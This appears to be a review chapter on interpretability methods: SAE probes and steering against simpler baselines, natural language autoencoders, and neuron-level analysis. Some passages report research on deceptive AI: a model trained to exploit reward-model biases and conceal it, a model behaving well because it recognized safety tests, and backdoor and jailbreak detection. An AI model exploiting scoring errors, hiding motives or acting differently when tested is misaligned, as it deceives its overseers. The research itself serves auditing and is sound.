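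## Comparisons of SAE features with simpler methods

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, but researchers can test whether latents help with a task that has a right answer. If latents match the units that the network computes with, a classifier that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in its training data, so it should need fewer examples and work better on new kinds of text. Steering with a latent should change one aspect of the model's output without affecting the rest. Simpler methods can do these tasks without a dictionary, so an SAE's success is evidence that its latents match the network's units only if it does better than those methods.

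### Detecting known concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAEs with other detectors on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each text, they took the last token's activation vector from a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. They trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on these vectors, including logistic regression, which learns one direction and a threshold. For the SAE detectors, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those alone.

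They then imitated a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on new examples, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average score. They had expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, so they also tried training sets with as few as two examples, with only 5% of examples in one class, and with up to half the labels flipped. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions.

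In 2024, Bricken and co-workers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. They used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, not just its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied this method to 60 of their datasets, SAE probes outperformed the baseline more often, but much of the gain disappeared once the baseline also used the whole text.

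| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or whole text, whichever does better in validation | The same choice | 8.7% |

SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. (AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) The AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the latent did not fire on the French phrase. The model may well have a unit for the English phrase, so this failure is stronger evidence against the label than against the latent.

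### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, even when a jailbreak disguised it. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous instruction contains. They trained the detectors on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others.

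A linear probe on the activation vector was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 on the new kinds of request. Probes on a single SAE latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training set and did well on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat text closed only about half of the gap. The team had predicted that the SAE probes would be the ones to generalize well.

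They offered several explanations. The SAE may have missed or distorted some of the directions that matter, or its latents may represent accidental cues as clearly as genuine ones. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case a probe on a few latents would do worse than a linear probe even if the dictionary were perfect. Suppose the right answer depends equally on 100 features with perpendicular directions. A linear probe can learn the sum of all 100 directions. A probe limited to 20 of them, even if each latent is exactly right, can only learn a direction whose cosine with that sum is at most √(20/100), or about 0.45. Worse performance from a probe on a few latents is therefore weak evidence that the latents are wrong.

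In a second test, which avoids this limit, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction, which includes every active latent's contribution. On the new kinds of request, its AUC was 0.048 lower than that of the probe on the original vector, and 0.039 lower after the extra training on chat text. The SAE had therefore lost some of the model's information about harmful intent. This is direct evidence that the dictionary is incomplete, though it could still contain real features.

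Higher scores would not have proved that the latents were real either. In Korznikov and colleagues' comparison, partly random SAEs detected known concepts almost as well as fully trained ones. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a dictionary of the model's true features might only slightly outperform ordinary probes.

### Steering on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. They took their concepts from lists of labels for Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of four layers in two chat versions of Gemma 2. For each concept they generated 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. One of the simplest methods, difference-in-means, uses these examples to calculate a direction:

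w = (average activation vector with the concept) − (average without it)

The dot product with w detects the concept, and adding a multiple of w to the activation vector steers towards it.

A language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (a), followed the user's instruction (b) and was fluent (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

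An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero for any of the three grades makes the score 0. A method therefore gets no credit for inserting the concept into incoherent text.

Prompting the model to include the concept steered it best, followed by fine-tuning. A new method from Wu and colleagues, which learns one direction for both detection and steering, was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than both this method and difference-in-means at steering and at detection.

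SAE latents' loss to prompting is weak evidence against them, because developers train chat models to follow instructions and a prompt affects every layer. Their loss to difference-in-means is stronger evidence, because both methods push the activation vector in one direction at the same layer. That layer therefore contained a more effective direction for the concept than the one the SAE supplied. But the concepts were labels generated automatically from the text that activates a latent, and a latent's effect on the model's output may not match its label.

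In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore changed how they chose and labelled latents. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and looked for latents that were active on posts with a particular tag and inactive on others. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that scored low on a measure of their effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They also set the steering strength separately for each pair.

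With these changes, SAEs came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but still did worse than prompting. Some latents therefore steer much better than AxBench suggested, and poor labels and settings explain part of the earlier low scores. This doesn't show that an SAE can steer towards any concept a user might name, because Jørgensen and Hansen started from many tags and kept those for which the SAE had a promising latent. AxBench started from a list of concepts and tested each method on them. Jørgensen and Hansen's selection also requires labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

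### Cheap scores as predictors of usefulness

Comparing methods on practical tasks takes a lot of work, so researchers want scores that are easier to compute and that predict the results. SAEBench includes some tests based on practical tasks, such as one adapted from an experiment on removing dangerous knowledge from a model. But Chanin found several of the benchmark's scores unreliable, which limits how well they can predict an SAE's usefulness.

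Kantamneni and colleagues examined the most common proxy, reconstruction error at a given number of active latents. They built probes on eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs generally reconstruct activation vectors more accurately, but probes built on them were only slightly better, and the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers conclude that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

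The average readability of latents can mislead too. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE in which most latents fire on particular word pairs while a few unreadable ones do all the reconstruction. If 96,000 latents fired on word pairs and 4,000 did the reconstruction, 96% of the latents would be readable, but those would explain almost nothing. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent by how often it fires, which would reveal the 4,000 unreadable ones.

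How well a latent's interpretability predicts its usefulness for steering is also uncertain. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, Wang and co-workers found in 2025 that more interpretable latents tended to be somewhat more useful for steering, most clearly in JumpReLU SAEs with few active latents. Jørgensen and Hansen could steer with latents from SAEs with either many or few active latents, so a low number may not be essential for steering.

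### Concepts that nobody had named

In all these comparisons, the researchers knew the concept before they started. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts the researchers don't yet know. An example is finding out what makes people click on a headline, as opposed to detecting whether a text mentions dogs. The answer may be something familiar, such as surprise, but the researcher could not have named it in advance.

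Their main example is a method that Movva and co-workers developed in 2025 to generate hypotheses from text. It starts with texts that are each labeled with a number or category, such as headlines with a measure of reader engagement or speeches in Congress with the speaker's party. The method trains an SAE on the texts' embeddings, uses a statistical procedure to select the latents that predict the label, and has a language model describe each one. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models or counts of word sequences, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

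Errors in the latents do less harm when suggesting hypotheses than in detection. Once a latent has suggested protests, researchers can label the headlines for protests directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A latent that misses half of all protest headlines would fail as a detector, but its suggestion may still be correct. Because the test does not use the SAE, a confirmed hypothesis is little evidence that the embedding model uses a "protest" unit. It shows that the latents follow patterns in the texts that people can recognize, which might also be true of latents from a network with random weights.

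Peng and colleagues also cite work that found unexpected patterns in the data used to train chatbots. People comparing pairs of answers often preferred toxic ones and tended to reject those that emphasized environmental sustainability.

SAEs have also helped to find faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless training requests from the harmful ones. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have used punctuation to tell the two sets apart. The researchers corrected the data before training their probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score.

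Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. One latent separated human writing from ChatGPT's mainly by firing on full stops, because the machine-written texts in that dataset more often ended with one. Another fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset had labelled as grammatical. The researchers then found that logistic regression could also have revealed both problems. For the first, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looked at what it responded to most. SAEs therefore need to be compared with simpler methods as much when they are used to discover unknown features of a dataset as when they are used to detect known ones. An SAE still has the advantage of splitting a difference between two datasets into several clues, whereas a single classifier gives only one.

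### Whole turns instead of single tokens

Safety researchers who use an SAE to find out why a model behaved badly can end up with too many activations to read. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 500-token answer produces 50,000 activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. To reduce this number, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a collection of preliminary results, averages the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and trains an SAE on the averages. With the same number of active latents, the 500-token answer produces 100 activations.

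They tried this on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. In one test conversation, the user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The most active latents in an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent in the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both kinds of SAE. Given only a list of latents, it picked the matching turn out of ten 74% of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95% of the time with the ordinary ones, which often reveal exact words. Asked which list described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged one 77% of the time. These results suggest that averaging makes an SAE's output easier to use, but Anthropic compared the new SAE only with another SAE, and not with the obvious simpler method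 of having a language model read and summarize the turn.

### Descriptions in sentences

A newer rival to SAEs describes an activation vector in ordinary sentences and has no dictionary at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such systems, called NLAs, for several Claude models. An NLA works with three copies of the same language model:

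1. The first copy, which training leaves unchanged, reads a text and provides an activation vector from one of its layers.
2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives this vector in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a short description of it.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. It has no layers beyond the one that the vector came from.
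4. Training adjusts the second and third copies to reduce the squared difference between the two vectors. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The team therefore first trained both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model. After this, the NLAs explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the vectors, rising to 60 to 80% by the end of training. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a hidden code, the team paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems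 to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

NLAs have led to at least one confirmed discovery. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user early on as really being a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

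The descriptions also contain invented details. In an example from Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not occur in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

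Readers can check an invented quotation against the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's internal reasoning this way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer something plausible that the vector doesn't contain. An SAE latent can have a misleading label, but its activation is a simple calculation from the vector. NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they generate about 500 tokens per vector.

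### Looking for a hidden motive

Auditing games test whether such tools can find something that researchers have deliberately hidden. In one game, Marks and co-workers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. They first trained it on texts that included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An auditor wins by discovering that the model knowingly exploits errors in the scoring.

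Bricken and co-workers found that AI auditors could win with an SAE trained on texts that included the invented documents, but not with one trained without them. The SAE may have served mainly as an elaborate search engine for suspicious training texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an SAE and an NLA only on general text, and gave them to an auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

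According to Anthropic, the auditor without access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably improve the win rate in any version of the game. They revealed latents for individual habits, such as including chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive behind them. The latents may have been accurate, but the dictionary may have lacked the concept that the auditor needed.

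The comparison favors the NLA because its verbalizer and reconstructor began as copies of the target model, which had already been trained on the invented documents. The verbalizer may have identified the motive partly from that training. This is acceptable in a real audit, where the developers have the model, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what the activation vectors contain. Even with the NLA, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time. When the auditor could search the first-stage training texts, which included the invented documents, plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

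### Conclusions at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind decided in March 2025 to give SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own probing results alone would not have justified this. Other negative results on probing, steering and the removal of knowledge also influenced them, as did the small number of convincing successes after so much work. They considered it clear that current SAEs fall far short of finding a canonical set of true concepts, and they were not sure that such a set exists.

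In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended this reasoning to the whole field. It describes the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team now tries the simplest methods first and measures progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for a larger goal. Its members think they would have learned more about SAEs in 2024 from such tasks than from improving the balance between reconstruction and sparsity. They still consider SAEs powerful for unsupervised discovery, but recommend building a dataset instead when researchers already know what they want to study.

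*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The paper reports that SAEs did not do better than this simpler kind of steering.

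One reader objected to the change, arguing that nobody could have predicted the practical benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work and that demanding early results would discourage such discoveries. The team accepted that some researchers should continue with open-ended science, but its members disagreed about how many. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a wider debate between this pragmatic view and a more ambitious one, defended by Leo Gao, that researchers should still aim to understand networks fully from the bottom up.

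In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that its researchers had learned a great deal from SAEs and attribution graphs, but that trained people still have to interpret the output carefully. Anyone can read the output of NLAs, which Anthropic has used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release and plans to keep using in such investigations. Its researchers try to confirm what an NLA suggests by independent methods before they fully trust it, and they consider NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Anthropic has also continued to work on SAEs, and its work on turn-averaged SAEs came out in June 2026.

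## Single neurons re-examined against learned features

The simplest alternative to a trained dictionary is the network's own neurons, which need no further training and leave no reconstruction error. In a 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for readability, and circuit researchers mostly stopped using neurons after that, even as a baseline. Several groups included them in comparisons again in 2026.

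### Gated neurons and their poles

These groups mostly studied models from the Llama and Qwen families, whose neurons have an extra gating step. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of its input, a gate value g and a second value u, and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × s(g)

The factor s(g) rises from 0 for very negative g to 1 for very positive g. If g is 2 and u is 3, SiLU(g) is about 1.76 and the activation is about 5.3. If u is −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3. If g is −2, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation has a magnitude below 1 for either value of u.

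A ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive, but a gated neuron's can also be strongly negative. The gated neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is a fixed vector, so a negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one. Different inputs can cause the positive and negative activations, so researchers describe these two ends of the neuron, called poles, separately.

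### Inside the MLP and after it

Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 "neurons" to explain half of a small model's performance on subject-verb agreement, but fewer than 100 nodes in a circuit of latents. But their MLP "neurons" were the coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using the activations inside the MLP instead.

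MLP activations have a privileged basis because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, whereas the model only adds the MLP's output to the residual stream. If only one neuron in a layer is active, nearly all 4,096 coordinates of the output are still nonzero, because the neuron's output vector has an entry for each of them. A circuit built from output coordinates may therefore need thousands of nodes to describe what one neuron does.

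Arora and colleagues used the same four agreement tasks, choosing the units on 300 pairs of sentences and testing them on 40 other pairs. Switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. The rest of the gap came from how they chose the units.

The earlier method, which averages slopes at ten points, takes ten backward passes and gives noisy estimates in deep models. RelP takes one backward pass through a linear version of the model. It changes four kinds of step:

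- Where the model divides a vector by its size, RelP keeps the divisor fixed at its value for this input.
- In SiLU, it keeps s(g) fixed, so that the function becomes multiplication by a constant.
- It keeps the attention pattern fixed.
- Where the model multiplies two values, it halves the slope for each.

These rules make the contributions add up to the true total. In the product 2 × 3 = 6, the slope with respect to the first number is 3, so its contribution is 2 × 3 = 6. The second number's contribution is also 3 × 2 = 6. They sum to 12, twice the real product, and halving corrects this. Holding s(g) constant also keeps the total correct. At g = 2, the constant 0.88 gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which is SiLU(2), whereas the true slope of 1.09 would give 2.18.

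A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two sentences of a pair, multiplied by the slope from the linear version. RelP only selects the neurons, and the final test runs in the original model with all other neurons set to their average values.

A circuit of about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. It was about as sparse as a circuit made from SAEs trained on the MLP outputs, even though the SAE circuit could include error terms as nodes. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the result.

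This removes one of the main arguments for using latents instead of neurons, but a small circuit isn't necessarily interpretable. The 200 neurons also don't perform the task alone, because the attention layers keep running while the other neurons are held at their average values.

To test how readable neurons are, Arora and colleagues reused the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. With RelP, they found 257 important neurons, then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into the six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoder latents in a different model. Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing one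 "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

The effect of that one neuron across many questions is the best evidence here, since the researchers didn't have to choose a new neuron for each question. The six groups are weaker evidence because the researchers knew which groups to look for and left out more than 200 of the 257 neurons. Some labels are also imprecise. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by searching for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

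Some learned units may be neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder latents as "neurons in disguise". If so, part of what a transcoder learns was already available from the model's neurons, without training a transcoder.

### The cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit

Small circuits are compatible with superposition, since a network could pack many features into its neurons and still use only a few neurons for one task. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the classic cases. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped make the case for superposition. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's project to label neurons with GPT-4.

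On his account, networks group things into a neuron only because they are similar. Under superposition, a network short of neurons would also group unrelated things, because they rarely interfere. We could then learn almost nothing about a neuron's purpose from the list of things that activate it.

He began with the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the two share a pointed V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate the neuron, and that rounded shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

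These examples support the new label, because someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would not have predicted that it would respond to flames or pool tables. But the V shape does not explain why the images that researchers built to activate the neuron in 2020 also contained whiskers and fur, which would not help activate a pure shape detector. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata narrowed the claim in a revision of 30 October, which says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share.

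The car circuit is more important, because it gave superposition its name. To recover the car signal from the dog neurons, a later neuron would need weights that add up the car signal from several of them and cancel the dog signal. Cammarata reports that no neuron has such weights. He considers the circuit ordinary generalization, and knows of no other published circuit with the form that superposition requires.

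The original example is not convincing without a later part of the network that uses it. The three neurons that together identified "social security" in Pythia don't fully replace it, because an outside classifier added up their activations. Checking whether Pythia's later layers use the same sum would directly test Cammarata's claim.

### InceptionV1 with a newer architecture

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he added architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, 99 to 100% were easy to interpret, with the training data and model size unchanged. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. The smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate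 neurons for particular cars.

This is Cammarata's strongest evidence, because it bears on a prediction from Elhage and colleagues' toy models, where reducing the number of dimensions made unrelated sparse features share them. In the retrained networks, reducing the size produced broader neurons instead. However, "easily interpretable" is a judgement rather than a measurement. InceptionV1 also has far less to represent than a language model, since it learns to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. And although an improved network with readable neurons shows that messy ones were avoidable, it doesn't show what made the original ones messy. To investigate that, Cammarata retrained the original design and followed the least readable neurons he could find as they developed. They spread into neighbouring concepts rather than unrelated ones.

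*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the model's early layers and found curve detectors that don't appear as single neurons, filling gaps in the known family. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. The extra curve detectors may not require superposition, though. A curve at an angle between the angles that two neighbouring neurons detect would partly activate both, and an SAE could learn a separate latent for that combination.

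### Recursive generalization

Some neurons in language models respond to seemingly unrelated things. Cammarata explains most of these neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training and each new branch resembles an earlier one. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", anyone who saw only those two responses would call the neuron polysemantic.

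Other neurons seem arbitrary until someone decodes their inputs. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example of a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The addresses decoded to words containing "pr", and the Bengali was also connected to "pr". The neuron resembles the base64 latent that puzzled Bricken and colleagues until they decoded its examples.

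Cammarata lists five reasons why a neuron might look polysemantic: poor tools, poor explanations, poor learning by the network, recursive generalization and superposition. He doesn't rule out superposition, but thinks the other four explain nearly all cases.

### From 1.7% to 90%

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The 2023 labelling project had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though thezvi points out that the 90% and 1.7% figures don't measure the same thing.

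| Study | Model | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that met the project's most generous standard | 1.7% |
| Cammarata's new sample, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata's audit, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | about 90% |

The middle row, which Hindustan Times reports from a random sample of 500 neurons, uses the same model. Sampling error could shift the figure by only about four percentage points. The rise from 1.7% to 70% therefore comes from better tools and a different standard, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test if its description doesn't predict how strongly it will fire on each word.

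Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought that the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. IBTimes UK quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The disagreement is partly about weak activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the time. Counting the weak activations as well as the strong ones gives this neuron several meanings instead of one. He argues that the exact percentage matters less than why things share a neuron, and that weaker activations mostly add related things. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations, though he calls these samples relatively small.

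Nanda also worries about completeness. According to Hindustan Times, he thinks it will be hard to guarantee that an account of a neuron leaves nothing out, and that two neurons with innocent labels could have another role when they fire together. Cammarata's figures allow for this, since 2 to 4% of poles are unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so that would be between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. His answer is that the explanations constrain one another, as in a crossword, so each gap becomes easier to fill as others are filled. This is plausible for known gaps, but less reassuring about a wrong label that seems to fit.

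### The companion paper

Cammarata called his essay a working hypothesis and promised a technical paper, which appeared on 10 November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLP's blocks.

They first tested how much the weak activations matter. Setting the weakest 92.2% to zero on each pass through the model increased its loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This answers the objection that weak activations account for most of what a neuron does. If Qwen's neurons have one main feature and several minor ones, like many in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, the minor ones contribute little on average. A rare behaviour could still depend on weak activations without much effect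 on the average loss.

Tigges and colleagues then studied what a neuron does rather than just what activates it. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped the resulting small circuits into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

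Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested it in three ways:

- A judge model used it to tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model used it to simulate the neuron's strong activations. Putting these in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from deleting the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
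- A model used it to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The 95% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Random text contains few near misses, so a label that is too broad can pass, as "stop" did in Gao and colleagues' example. False alarms are also a problem when a neuron rarely fires. If it fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, the judge would find 95 of the 100 real cases but raise 495 false alarms. The simulation is a much harder test, because the description has to reproduce the neuron's effect on the model. But it covers only strong activations, so it can't settle the argument over the weak ones.

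### Anthropic's return to neurons

Two posts from Anthropic on 23 November reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons write to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) answers three objections: that single neurons fire on unrelated inputs, that representations change between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons.

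One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron makes the same contribution in both cases, though it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automated description based on what activates it doesn't mention "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

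This figure concerns outputs, so it doesn't contradict studies that found neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. It also depends on recognizing the concepts in a neuron's vector, so the count might miss a contribution that the researchers' tool could not express in words.

To test the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They agree with the critics that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable, much as the colour-and-shape code spreads an object over two plain neurons.

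The other post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests practical uses of neurons, selected by the examples that activate them most, their automated descriptions and what they write to the residual stream. These neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents had also done worse than trained classifiers. In steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods, which is a better result than SAEs achieved on AxBench, though the tests differ.

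Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, including backdoors, which appear only after a particular trigger. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Neurons suit this comparison because fine-tuning leaves them in the same places, whereas two separately trained SAEs can divide the same activations into different latents. In another case study, they examined models trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

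### Networks designed to be readable

Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 became readable as a side effect of improvements made for other reasons. Other researchers have changed networks on purpose to make their units easier to read. In June 2022 Anthropic's series Transformer Circuits Thread presented *Softmax Linear Units*, an activation function that increases the share of neurons that seem to match concepts people understand. The function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax over the whole layer:

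SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …)

In a layer of three neurons, SoLU turns the inputs 4, 0 and 0 into about 3.9, 0 and 0, and the inputs 4, 4 and 4 into about 1.3 each. It leaves a feature with its own neuron almost unchanged but weakens one that is spread over several neurons. The spread-out pattern is still there, however, and a later step that rescales the vector could make it larger again.

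In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and co-workers at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. Arora and colleagues cite this work as evidence that sparse architectures help interpretability. They suggest that gated neurons and mixtures of experts may already be moving ordinary models in the same direction, which would help explain why Llama's neurons did so well. Nobody has tested this explanation by training otherwise identical models with and without these components.

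### Related or unrelated?

With enough effort, people can find a link between almost any two things. The defenders of grandmother cells did this when they proposed that a cell that responds to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda represents the Jedi. To guard against this, researchers could ask people to rate how related pairs of things are, without telling them which pairs activate the same neuron and which activate different ones. If neurons group similar things, the same-neuron pairs should score clearly higher.

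The two theories also differ in several predictions that don't rely on anyone's sense of what is related.

| Test | If neurons group similar things | If networks pack unrelated things |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from another random start | The same things share a neuron again | Different things share a neuron |
| Make the layers narrower | Neurons cover broader categories | Neurons cover more unrelated things |
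| Count how often the things occur together | They may often occur together | They rarely occur together |
| Trace what later neurons read | They use what the things have in common | They combine neurons to separate the things |

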